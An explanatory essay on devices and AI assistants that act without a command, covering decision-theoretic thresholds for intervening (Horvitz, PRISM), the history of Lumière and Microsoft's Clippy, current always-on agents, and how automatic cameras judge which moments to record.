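# Devices that decide for themselves when to act

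## What it means for a device to act without a command

Some cameras, household appliances and software assistants act without being asked, because they infer that somebody would want them to. OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) gives a typical example. A dot is an assistant that runs all the time and works across its owner's apps. In the example, a dot detects that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The example suggests that the owner never told the dot to watch television prices.

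Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied this kind of behaviour since the 1990s, and the basic difficulty is still that the device has to infer from partial evidence whether a person would want it to act now. It can act too rarely or too often. A dot that stays silent costs its owner $300, but one that reports every price change on everything the owner ever bought is a nuisance, and the owner will probably turn it off.

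Companies usually call such behaviour "proactive". The narrower term *unprompted action* is more useful. It means an action that a device starts from its own inference, when neither a command nor a preset rule determined that it should happen then. A *preset rule* is an instruction given in advance that fully specifies both the trigger and the action.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on assistants built on language models, gives four conditions for acting without a command. First, the system introduces something the person's instruction did not entail, which may be an occasion for help, a moment to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment in the outside world. Second, it has a real alternative, such as staying silent or only finishing the task it was given. Third, it chooses based on beliefs about the person's aims, the surroundings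 and the consequences. Fourth, its objective includes a benefit the person would endorse, or a benefit to a task the two share.

The television case meets all four conditions. The owner had given no instruction about the price, the dot could have let the sale pass, it acted on an estimate that the owner would like the money back, and the money goes to the owner. If the owner had said in November, "tell me if anything I bought this autumn gets cheaper", the message about the television would have followed from a preset rule. The same action can therefore be prompted or unprompted, depending on what the person said beforehand.

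The condition about benefit concerns what the system is designed to achieve, so a dot that pesters its owner about a television the owner has already returned still counts as acting without a command, even though it acts badly. The condition excludes a speaker that plays an advertisement because it infers that the household is about to go shopping, at least if only the advertiser gains. That exclusion is a little awkward, because the speaker raises the same questions of timing as any helpful device, and outsiders often cannot tell whom a company has designed its product to benefit. The definition relies mainly on the other three conditions.

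### Hard cases

Tang and colleagues use a kitchen timer as an example of a device that acts unprompted without deciding anything, because the person who set it chose when it would ring. Their test is whether the system still has to make a choice about the trigger and the action at the time it acts.

A motion-sensor light fails the same test. Movement closes a circuit and the lamp comes on. If a cat sets it off at night, the result is unwelcome, but this is not a misjudgment, because the light makes no estimate of what anyone wants. A doorbell camera is harder to classify because it has to infer, often with a neural network, whether the shape on the step is a person or a bush. But an owner who has switched on alerts for people at the door has already decided that a person there means an alert, so the camera's inference does not make the alert unprompted. For that, the camera would have to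 infer something about whether the alert is wanted.

When a smart speaker answers because it mistook a word on television for its wake word, it is responding to a misheard command. To the people in the room, it seems to be acting on its own initiative because nobody asked it anything. But the speaker was applying a fixed rule, to start listening when it hears the wake word, and it misidentified the sound. It never weighed whether the household would like to hear from it.

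A wake-word detector also computes a probability and trades wrong activations against missed ones, but it differs from a device that acts without a command in how its errors can be fixed. A recording of the room settles whether anyone said the wake word, so a perfect detector would eliminate such errors. No improvement in hearing would let a speaker determine whether a family wants to be told in the middle of dinner that rain is coming, because that requires information about the family.

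Some thermostats write their own schedules after recording when people turn the heat up and down. At six on a winter morning, such a thermostat behaves like a timer: it starts the boiler because the schedule is set to 20 degrees. But the device inferred that schedule without anyone giving it as an instruction. The four conditions don't fit this case perfectly, because at six o'clock the thermostat may have no choice left to make. The sensible reading is that the device acted unprompted earlier, when it wrote or revised the schedule, and that each morning's heating carries out that decision. If the owner reviews and confirms the schedule, it becomes a preset rule from then on.

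When someone switches on a camera that picks its own shots, such as Google's Clips, and puts it on a shelf, they are in a sense commanding it to take pictures. But they don't tell it when to take them, so each shot is an unprompted action within a task that a person started.

Assistants that extend a task have the same structure, but it is harder to tell when they are acting without a command. Tang and colleagues exclude choices of wording, search path or implementation for something the person has already requested, so comparing four airlines before booking a requested flight doesn't count. If the assistant also notices that the traveller's passport expires the week before departure, and mentions it, it has added a subgoal. Checking the calendar for a clash is less clear, because some people would take that to be part of what "book me a flight" means. The definition depends on what an instruction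 entails, which can't be settled exactly for ordinary requests in ordinary language. A clarifying question can also count if the assistant could have gone ahead on an assumption but judged that asking was better. It doesn't count if the assistant's makers require it to ask every time.

The same reasoning excludes smoke alarms and any other device that must raise the alarm once a condition holds. Because such a device has no option to stay silent, it does not decide whether to sound the alarm.

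Whether a device acts without a command does not depend on long memory or autonomy, two features that often appear in advertising. A device needs no long memory to warn its owner about a pan on fire, and an assistant that searches ten years of email to answer its owner's question is still responding to a request. Autonomy here means working for a long time without supervision. An assistant can work all night on an explicit request, and it can also offer one sentence of unrequested advice and then do nothing more.

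### From sensing to feedback

Devices as different as a camera and an email assistant run roughly the same loop. Tang and colleagues divide it into estimating the situation, deciding whether to intervene, constructing the action and adapting to feedback. It helps to add sensing as a separate first step.

The device *senses* by taking in video frames, sound, temperatures, messages or the contents of a screen. Nearly all of this input requires no action. The device has to pick out *decision moments* from it, points at which it could act and must choose whether to. An email assistant might have one for each message, and a camera several every second. How the designer defines these moments affects every error rate reported later, because the same hour can contain five of them or five thousand.

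It then estimates things that it can't observe directly, including two that recur in the research, *salience* and *interruptibility*. Salience is the device's estimate of how much a moment matters, computed from what it senses. Interruptibility is how little an interruption would disrupt a person at that moment. When a parcel arrives while the owner is in the shower, salience is fairly high and the owner's interruptibility is low. The device uses estimates like these to calculate a probability that the owner wants it to act.

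Next the device *decides* whether to act. In the simplest design, it acts if the probability that its action is wanted is above a *threshold*. It also decides how far to go, or its *depth of action*. It may only observe, notify or ask, prepare something, or carry it out. The device can also stay silent, which is rarely a final decision. In Tang and colleagues' model, the value of silence includes the chance to keep watching and step in later with better evidence.

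The decision also depends on *permission*, which is consent that a person has actually given to a kind of action, rather than an estimate. Tang and colleagues keep it in a separate ledger that only a verified act of consent, change of scope or withdrawal can alter. Even a high estimated probability that the owner would say yes does not change the ledger.

The device *acts*, which includes choosing the words and the channel. A chime and a silent line on a phone can carry the same news, but the chime is more disruptive. Finally, the device *takes in feedback*. People accept, answer and correct its suggestions. They also ignore a suggestion or undo what the device did, and when the device uses such behaviour to evaluate its own actions, that is *implicit feedback*. The device sees a rejection after a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent it usually gets no information about whether help was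 needed, because an owner who never hears about the cheaper television doesn't know to complain.

The loop can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is an unprompted action that was not wanted. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, about an earlier product, gives the example of getting "tips for a project you already completed". A *miss* occurs when action was wanted but the device did nothing. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so only better estimates can reduce both.

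A threshold works as its designer intended only if the device's probabilities match how often action is actually wanted, a property called *calibration*. Of all the moments to which a well-calibrated device gives 80 per cent, action is wanted at about 80 per cent. If the true figure is 60, a threshold that looked cautious produces false alarms at two in five of those moments. Good calibration is not enough by itself, though. If action is wanted at one moment in a hundred, a device that gives 1 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish that moment from the others.

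That one in a hundred is the *base rate*, the share of decision moments at which action is wanted. It strongly affects how many of a device's interventions are welcome. Suppose an assistant meets 1,000 decision moments in a week, and its owner wants it to act at 10 of them. It acts at 9 of those 10, and wrongly acts at 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. The owner wanted only 9 of these 59 interventions, roughly 15 per cent. If action were wanted at 200 of the 1,000 moments, the same assistant would make 180 wanted interventions and 40 unwanted ones, so 82 per cent would be welcome. A low base rate also makes plain accuracy a poor measure, as Tang and colleagues point out. In the first example, a device that never acted would be right 99 per cent of the time.

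### Where the idea came from

The idea of devices that act without a command is older than the technology to build them. In the late 1980s Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began to write about *ubiquitous computing*, in which many small computers spread through rooms and objects would replace the single desktop machine that takes up a person's full attention. So many computers would be unbearable if each one needed attention. In the mid-1990s Weiser and his colleague John Seely Brown argued for *calm technology*, which stays at the edge of a person's attention and moves to the centre only when there is reason to. Their best-known example was a plastic string that hung from a ceiling motor and twitched with the traffic on the office network. People could tell from the whirring that the network was busy, and otherwise forget about it.

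*Ambient intelligence* added decision-making, which the string lacked. Eli Zelkha and colleagues at the firm Palo Alto Ventures coined the term in the late 1990s. In workshops that Philips commissioned on the future of consumer electronics, they imagined homes whose devices would recognise who was present, adapt to those people and anticipate what they wanted. Philips opened a laboratory for the idea, HomeLab, in 2002. The two traditions conflict, because a device that anticipates what people want has many more occasions to bother them.

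### The assistants of late 2026

Most of the products that companies now sell as acting without a command are software that runs in a data centre and reaches people through their phones. An early example is Pulse, which OpenAI released in September 2025 as a preview for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. According to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Pulse did research on its own, drawing on a user's chats, feedback, email and calendar, and delivered the results as cards. OpenAI's Simo argued in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that Pulse would help "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask".

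OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". The Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns from feedback. Owners give their dots goals and define what the dots may do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). On 2 December the company extended dots from the Pro plan to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In *Dots opens up* (2026), Ortiz, a reporter who describes herself as sceptical about agents, set up a dot on her phone, gave it no further input, and began to receive observations that she said "amazed" her. This is one person's good experience, and she could not see what her dot had missed.

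Some of the uses on OpenAI's list start with a person's request. When the dot watches for apartments within a budget, somebody has set the budget, and the dot only has to judge which listings fit.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (September 2026) describes the same mixture of commanded and uncommanded action. Muse is a personal agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. "People just tell Muse what needs to get done" describes a commanded assistant, even when it keeps working after the owner closes the app. But Muse also remembers details that people mention only once and makes suggestions that Meta calls "unprompted". It can, for instance, turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

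Google's Gemini Spark is closest to the preset rule. Google presented it in May 2026 as an agent that acts "under your direction", and Gizmodo's *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark, a Personal AI Agent* reported that its functions included recurring tasks and triggers. In one demonstration, Spark built a document listing what each guest would bring to a block party and updated it whenever a relevant email arrived. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), written for the Australian release in July, stresses that Spark works in the background while the laptop is closed. This is autonomy, but it leaves open who decided what Spark should do. Google's change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), describes a feature that is harder to classify. Since 30 June, Spark's schedules have been better at monitoring topics such as finance, sports and local events. Asking for the score every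 Saturday only sets a timer, but a person who asks to hear about anything important in local news chooses the subject and leaves the device to judge, each time, what is important enough to mention.

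## Weighing the benefit of acting against its cost

An assistant that watches the local news for its owner needs a standard for what is important enough to mention. The best-known standard comes from decision theory. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that a program should act on its own only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

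Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote the paper during a dispute over software agents. Some researchers wanted agents that would sense what people were doing and take over part of the work. Others thought the effort would be better spent on menus, icons and other tools that people operate themselves. Horvitz wanted a mixture, in which either the person or the program could take the next step. He complained that existing agents guessed badly at people's goals, ignored the costs of acting, and picked bad moments to act.

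Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It did this with a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, which Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. That is probably a much larger share than in a real inbox, and a classifier trained this way can overstate the probability unless someone corrects for the difference.

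Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment that the user could edit. If the message mentioned only "next week", LookOut opened the calendar at that week and left the rest to the user.

Much of LookOut's design was meant to keep wrong guesses from bothering the user. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment. If the user said "go away", it nodded and disappeared. If the user said nothing, it made an apologetic gesture and left, but it waited longer first when LookOut had estimated a higher probability that the user wanted one. Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut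 timed its offers accordingly. He reported no trial comparing how well people did with and without LookOut.

### Deriving the threshold

The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each one a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user. Two differences between these numbers settle the decision. Let $b$ be what the user gains if the program acts, instead of staying silent, when the action is wanted. Let $c$ be what the user loses if it acts, instead of staying silent, when the action is unwanted. If $p$ is the probability that the action is wanted, acting is better than silence when

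$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. Suppose acting is worth 10 if the user wants it and −5 if not, and silence is worth 0 either way. Then $b$ is 10, $c$ is 5, and the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3. The device should act whenever the chance that the user wants it to is above 1/3, even if the action is more likely to be unwelcome than welcome, because in this example a welcome action does twice as much good as an unwelcome one does harm.

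Only the ratio of $c$ to $b$ matters, so nobody has to define a unit of utility. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. Anyone who sets a threshold of 90 per cent implicitly treats an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a miss.

The threshold also depends on the situation. In Horvitz's examples, it rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action is then worse, and it can fall on a larger screen, because an unwanted window covers less of it. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear. If this user lost 5, instead of 0, when the device stayed silent and help was wanted, $b$ would rise to 15 and the threshold would drop from 1/3 to 1/4.

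### Asking as a third option

A device can also ask first. Suppose asking is worth 7 if the user wants the action, a little less than acting straight away because the user has to answer. If the user doesn't want the action, asking is worth −1, because dismissing a question is easier than undoing an action. The expected values are then $15p-5$ for acting, $8p-1$ for asking and 0 for silence. Asking is better than silence when $p$ is above 1/8, and acting is better than asking when $p$ is above 4/7. The old threshold of 1/3 no longer matters, because at that probability asking is better than both acting and silence.

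If the user is in a meeting, an unwanted action has a value of $-20$ and an unwanted question $-4$, while the values of wanted ones stay the same. The expected values become $30p-20$ for acting and $11p-4$ for asking, and both switching points move up.

| | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moment | below 1/8 (12.5%) | 1/8 to 4/7 | above 4/7 (57%) |
| In a meeting | below 4/11 (36%) | 4/11 to 16/19 | above 16/19 (84%) |

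At a probability of 30 per cent, the device should ask at an ordinary moment and keep quiet in the meeting. At 70 per cent, it should act at an ordinary moment but ask in the meeting.

Asking is worthwhile only when the question is a small burden. If a question were worth 4 when the user wanted the action and −2 when not, the range in which asking is best would shrink to a single point, where the probability that the user wants the action is 1/3. If either value were lower, the device should never ask. Tang and colleagues show that the information from a question is worth nothing if no answer would change the device's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later options, although asking might still be polite.

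They also extend the calculation to any number of options, such as sending a notification or preparing a draft. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against $p$. The device should choose the option with the highest line, so its choice changes only where two lines cross. Some options may never be highest. In the example, the lines get steeper from silence to asking to acting, so as $p$ rises, the device never switches from acting back to asking, or from asking back to silence. Tang and colleagues rightly do not assume that real options always follow this order, since a long series of questions can be more of a burden than a draft saved in a folder.

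### Lumière and the paperclip

Horvitz had already seen a product go wrong in deciding when to interrupt. In 1993 he and his colleagues had started Lumière, a project to infer what users of office software were trying to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, posted online in 2013) describes an early experiment with the spreadsheet program Excel. Human experts in another room watched users' screens and typed advice to them. The researchers had told the users that an experimental help system was following their work and would sometimes offer advice.

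The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure about both the goal and whether help was worth giving. Poor advice misled users. They took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental, and they began trying the features it mentioned. The expert in the other room took this as confirmation of the guess and gave more bad advice. With practice, the experts gave less advice and worded it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Implicit feedback can also be misleading, since a user may follow a suggestion that doesn't serve their goal.

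The researchers then built a prototype for Excel around a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables connected by probabilities that the program updates as evidence comes in. The prototype estimated which of about 40 problems a user had from evidence such as whether the user wandered through several menus, paused after a burst of activity, or closed a dialog box straight after opening it. It also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment, and offered help only when that probability passed a threshold the user had set.

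The offer appeared in a small window with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". In a later account, *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz calls the slider a "volume control" for interruptions. The user could keep typing while the window was open, and if the user ignored it, it closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother". The prototype then made no further offer until its ranking of the user's likely problems changed.

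Microsoft released a descendant of this work in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, the animated character most people remember as Clippy the paperclip. It covered up to thousands of possible goals in each application, far more than the prototype, but it used only a few recent actions, kept no lasting profile of its user and did not estimate the user's skill. Microsoft left out the component that decided when to interrupt. Horvitz and colleagues explain that users got the results of the Bayesian inference only when they asked for help. The Office team wrote a fairly simple set of rules to bring the character forward uninvited. Horvitz recalls that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that the character would distract people. The Economist (2000) gave the same account of the two systems and said that the simpler one added to many users' annoyance.

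Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, tells the product team's side in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. The team wanted the Assistant to imitate the colleague down the hall who knows the software and can see where somebody is stuck. He writes that early users often liked the character, and that "really the mistake" was one trigger. When someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. Those who accepted its help got a complicated series of forms, most of which went unused. Sinofsky also thinks the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time, because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He was hurt when the researcher behind it told The Economist that Microsoft had used too little of it.

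The researchers' account of what shipped is more reliable, since they published the details in 1998 while still working closely with the Office division. It is unclear whether their version would have done better, because the prototype handled 40 problems in one program and neither side describes a test of its interruptions on the scale of Office.

The letter tip shows how the rule can be misapplied. Somebody who types "Dear Anna" is very probably writing a letter, but $p$ has to be the probability that this person wants help with it, which is far lower, since most people know how to write a letter. The benefit was also small, given what followed a "yes". If help with a letter is worth 1 and an unwanted interruption costs 5, $p$ must exceed 5/6 to justify showing the tip. The word "Dear" triggered the tip without any such estimate, just as a cat triggers the motion-sensor light.

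Timing was only part of what people disliked about the paperclip character. Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, called it "almost a textbook case of what not to do", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. In his thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, he found that people's reactions to such agents could depend on whether the agent looked like a character, how it was labeled and whether it observed ordinary manners. The harm of an unwanted action therefore depends partly on how it is presented.

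A critic quoted in SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* contrasts the paperclip, Microsoft's Office Assistant, with the red line that word processors draw under misspelled words. The line is often wrong, for instance about surnames, but it interrupts nobody and the writer can ignore it. When $c$ is that small, a device can use a very low threshold for acting. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001, according to Fortune (2016), and later dropped it.

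### The value of waiting

The calculations so far leave out the option of staying silent now and acting later. Suppose the utilities are those for an ordinary moment and the probability that the user wants the action is 40 per cent. Acting now has an expected value of 1, and asking has an expected value of 2.2. Suppose also that in a minute the device can determine for certain whether the user wants the action, but the delay lowers the value of a wanted action from 10 to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 8, or 3.2, so the device should wait. It should act at once only if the probability is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the delay halved the value of a wanted action to 5, waiting would be worth 2, and asking would be slightly better.

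The example makes waiting look better than it usually is, because new evidence rarely settles the matter so completely. But it shows why Tang and colleagues hold that an estimate of need is generally not enough to base a decision on. A device might estimate that its owner is equally likely to want to hear about a smoking pan and about a discount that lasts until Sunday, but only the pan needs to be mentioned right away. They add that the quality of the available help and the risk of carrying it out can also differ between two moments with the same probability of need.

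A device that can choose to wait is harder to build than one that uses a threshold, because it needs some model of what it is likely to learn by waiting and how fast the opportunity will fade. The designers of many systems avoid this by writing fixed rules or training a model on examples labelled "help" or "don't help". Tang and colleagues point out that such labels can't easily represent the value of waiting.

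### Separating need from acceptance

Another refinement splits the single probability $p$ in two. A programmer whose automated tests keep failing may need help and still reject it in the middle of a delicate edit. People also accept suggestions they had no need of. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate the probability that the person needs help, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the probability that the person would accept an offer, $p_{\text{accept}}$. With $C_{\text{FA}}$ for the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{FN}}$ for the cost of a miss, their device steps in when

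$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}}.$$

The derivation compares two expected costs. Stepping in costs $C_{\text{FA}}$ if the person rejects the offer, so its expected cost is $(1-p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{\text{FA}}$. Silence costs $C_{\text{FN}}$ if the person needed the help and would have accepted it, so its expected cost is $p_{\text{accept}}\,p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}$. When need is certain, the acceptance threshold for stepping in reduces to Horvitz's $c/(b+c)$. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the device requires a 33 per cent chance of acceptance when need is certain, 50 per cent when the probability of need is 50 per cent, and 83 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

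The derivation has a gap because the formula includes no penalty for offering help that a person accepts but doesn't need. In the tests, stepping in was correct only when the person both needed the help and would accept it.

PRISM also reserves lengthy reasoning for close calls. A fast pass produces the two estimates. If $p_{\text{accept}}$ falls within 0.1 of the threshold, the model makes a second, slower pass before it decides. This happened in about 11 per cent of cases.

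Fu and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, to use the rule and tested it on 233 held-back clips from ProactiveBench, a collection of recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. A panel of three larger models labelled each intervention as welcome or unwelcome, and its labels matched those of human volunteers on 89 per cent of a sample of 229 events. The trained model caught nearly all the moments when help was needed, and about 23 per cent of its interventions were false alarms. The false alarm rate was about 50 per cent for an earlier model built for the same benchmark and about 28 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model used as Qwen3-8B's teacher. When people judged the interventions, the trained model still had a lower false alarm rate than DeepSeek-R1, at 26 per cent compared with 30.

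When the method used acceptance as its only signal, 62.5 per cent of interventions were false alarms. The share was 29 per cent with need alone and 25 per cent with both signals. Fu and colleagues then reduced it to 23 per cent by recalibrating the probabilities, and calibration matters a good deal to the method. On the original model, before this training, the formula did worse than a plain threshold of 0.5. It had more misses, and 32 per cent of its interventions were false alarms, compared with 28 per cent for the threshold.

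False alarms made up 29 per cent of interventions when the model always answered fast, 25 per cent when it always reasoned slowly and, oddly, 21 per cent when it reasoned slowly only near the threshold. This mixed method took at most 196 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, against 312 for constant slow reasoning. Perhaps long reasoning sometimes leads the model to abandon a correct answer in easy cases. But with 233 clips, a difference of a few percentage points reflects only a handful of decisions, and the paper elsewhere reports 27 per cent for what appears to be the same setting.

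The abstract also gives a 22.78 per cent reduction in false alarms, which matches nothing in the main results, where the drop from the earlier model is 27 percentage points. In an appendix, the threshold rises with need, although the derivation implies that it should fall. The device became quieter when Fu and colleagues raised the relative penalty for false alarms, as the formula in the main text predicts, so the reversed version probably affected only a summary score. The gain from estimating need as well as acceptance is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact gain from selective slow reasoning is much less certain.

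Fu and colleagues derived almost the same threshold as Horvitz from research on cost-sensitive classification, without citing his 1999 paper. An considers such rediscovery typical in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of timing in always-on assistants. According to An, researchers between 1999 and 2017 carefully worked out the cost of interruptions but had no software capable of much useful action. Those who have built capable agents since 2024 have rediscovered that cost piecemeal, and the two groups have worked "almost without citing each other". The claim fits PRISM but is less true of the most recent work. Tang and colleagues build directly on Horvitz's comparison of action, dialogue and silence, and *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) cites him among its starting points.

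### The argument for the rule, and its weak points

Under this approach, a device should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting.

1. At a decision moment the device has several options, including silence, and each may leave people better or worse off.
2. Somebody can put these gains and losses on a common scale.
3. The device can estimate well enough how likely each outcome is.
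4. Under uncertainty, the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

The short version of the rule does not quite follow from this, because acting has to be better than the best alternative, which may be asking or waiting. In the ordinary-moment example at 40 per cent, acting has an expected benefit of 4 and an expected cost of 3, so the device should act under the rule, yet asking is worth more than twice as much as acting. Defenders of the rule can accept this correction without changing the rest of their position.

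The common scale is harder to defend. Nobody knows the cost of an interruption in units that can be compared with a refund or a finished spreadsheet, and measuring it is a research field in itself. One reply is that rough numbers are often good enough. If the true cost of an unwanted action is 10 and the designer has assumed 5, the correct threshold (leaving asking aside) is 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the device goes wrong only when its estimate lies between 1/3 and 1/2. A device whose estimates are mostly close to 0 or 1 will seldom make this error.

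But that reply assumes that somebody can discover when the numbers are badly off, which An doubts. Health apps can learn when to send a prompt by randomly sending or withholding it at different moments, then checking a short-term outcome that researchers have validated. General-purpose assistants have no such outcome. Acceptance is the obvious substitute, but PRISM's 62.5 per cent shows the risk of relying on it alone. Tang and colleagues likewise warn against simply maximising acceptance, trust or engagement.

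The probabilities are also open to doubt. Lumière's human experts were often unsure what a user wanted even while watching that user's screen, and when users rarely want a device to act, even small errors produce many false alarms. This is mostly an objection to careless use of the rule, since a device that correctly estimated a 5 per cent chance that its user wanted it to act would stay silent in most situations. But the rule does not protect users from a device that overestimates that chance.

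Each of the paperclip's tips took only a moment to dismiss, but Microsoft eventually lost people's willingness to have an assistant at all. A calculation that considers each moment separately leaves out this later harm. Tang and colleagues account for it by giving the device a budget for interruptions over a longer period, which attaches a penalty to each one. A penalty of 2 on every unprompted action raises the original threshold from 1/3 to 7/15, or 47 per cent. Somebody still has to choose the budget, and the right penalty changes from hour to hour. Fu and colleagues concede that their fixed penalties for misses and false alarms are unrealistic, because a miss matters more near a deadline and a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

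Acting can also burden people who never chose the device. Horvitz defined his utilities for the user, but a chime in a meeting disturbs everyone in the room. A designer could include the others in the calculation, but the device gets its feedback from its owner, so it has little information about the burden on anyone else. A designer who leaves that burden out will set the threshold for acting too low.

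Another objection is that some actions should be unavailable without permission, however good the expected result. Even a very large penalty for unwanted actions does not rule them out, because an assistant that is confident enough will still act. Suppose an assistant could renew its owner's insurance without consent, and the designer values this at 10 if the owner would have wanted it and at −1,000 if not. The assistant will renew if the probability that the owner would have wanted it is above 1,000/1,010, or just over 99 per cent. A bigger penalty only moves this threshold closer to 100 per cent. For this reason Tang and colleagues remove unauthorised actions from the list of options before weighing the rest, along with actions that carry too high a risk of severe harm. Asking for permission can stay on the list. Fu and colleagues also want a fixed limit on inaction, so that a device cannot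 hold back a critical security warning just because its user would probably dismiss it.

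## Salience: how automatic cameras choose a moment

Deciding when to act is easier for a camera that takes pictures by itself than for an assistant that speaks up. A photograph interrupts nobody and the owner can delete it, so the harm from one unwanted action in Horvitz's rule is close to zero. The camera must still estimate salience, which is hard, partly because a moment can matter in several ways.

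An automatic camera might estimate four things about a moment. *General interest* is how much the moment would appeal to an average viewer. *Personal significance* is how much it matters to the camera's owner. *Later value* is how much the owner will want to remember it years from now. *Acceptability* is whether it is all right to record the moment at all.

| Moment | General interest | Personal significance | Later value | Acceptable to record? |
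|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog pulls the cake off the table | high | moderate | moderate | yes |
| The girl, who is very shy, talks to a new classmate | low | high | moderate | yes |
| Her grandfather stacks the plates | low | low | high, if he dies the next year | yes |
| A guest's son cries because he has wet himself | high | low | low | no |

A camera that was very good at judging general interest would record the dog and the crying boy and miss the other two moments.

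In Google Design's *The UX of AI*, a designer of Google's Clips camera describes welling up with pride at footage of a son riding a bike in the park, because that day was a turning point in the boy's confidence. A stranger would see only a boy on a bike, and a program that analyses only the picture could not detect why the moment matters to the designer.

A moment's later value is even harder for a camera to judge, because the owner doesn't know it either. In *The formation of episodic autobiographical memory is predicted by mental imagery*, researchers asked 22 people to wear a small camera for ten days and switch it on twice a day for events they expected to be salient, which included subway rides and grocery shopping. According to the study's full title, mental imagery, self-reference and the details people had anticipated predicted memory, and a camera can't sense any of these.

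Whether a picture is acceptable to take is a matter of permission, and it should limit what the camera may do however striking the picture would be. Clips used familiarity as a substitute for permission. *The UX of AI* points out that people who smile or pose for a photographer give implicit consent, whereas an automatic camera has to infer who is familiar to its owner from how much time people spend with the owner and how often they appear in the frame. But a husband who hates being filmed may be the most familiar face in the house, and a guest did not choose to have the camera there.

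### Skin, light and timers

An early design, *StartleCam* (Healey and Picard, 1998), was triggered by changes in the wearer's body. It combined a wearable video camera with sensors that measured how well the wearer's skin conducted electricity. A sudden noise or a fright makes the sweat glands fill, and conductivity rises one to three seconds later. By then the cause may be over, so the camera has to hold the last few seconds of video in memory. Because more startling events produce stronger responses, Healey and Picard suggested two thresholds, so that the system could store the video after a small response and transmit it to other people only after a large one.

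Skin conductivity seems a promising measure of personal significance because it depends on the wearer's reaction, but it is noisy. Some people respond to every burst of white noise and others only to the first. People also have startle responses when nothing noteworthy has happened, and Healey and Picard concede that StartleCam would then fail even if its detection algorithm worked perfectly. A better sensor would not prevent these false alarms, because the startle response is real.

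Microsoft's SenseCam, which hung from a cord around the neck, reacted mostly to its surroundings. *SenseCam* (Hodges, Williams and colleagues, 2006) describes a simple set of triggers. The camera took a photo after a significant change in light, temperature or sound level, when it was stationary and its infrared sensor detected movement, or when 30 seconds had passed without a photo. Wearers or their carers could switch off individual sensors in a text file, and the camera logged what triggered each photo.

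These triggers are preset rules, and the camera does not estimate whether anyone wants the picture. The designers hoped that a change in the surroundings would often coincide with a significant event. They considered taking pictures constantly and choosing the best ones later, but this would have used too much power and memory, and they thought a camera that recorded all the time would worry people more. The battery lasted just under 12 hours when the camera took a photo every five seconds, and almost 24 hours when it took one every 30 seconds.

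SenseCam was meant to take pictures that would be valuable later. In a 12-month trial, a patient with amnesia who regularly looked through the pictures could recall previously forgotten events. This was only one patient, but the result suggests that pictures can be useful without being attractive. Laursen writes in *A Memorable Device* that a typical wearer came home with 2,000 to 3,000 "fragmentary, artless images", and that they may help memory because they are fragmentary and artless. A camera that kept only the pictures a stranger would enjoy might therefore be a worse memory aid.

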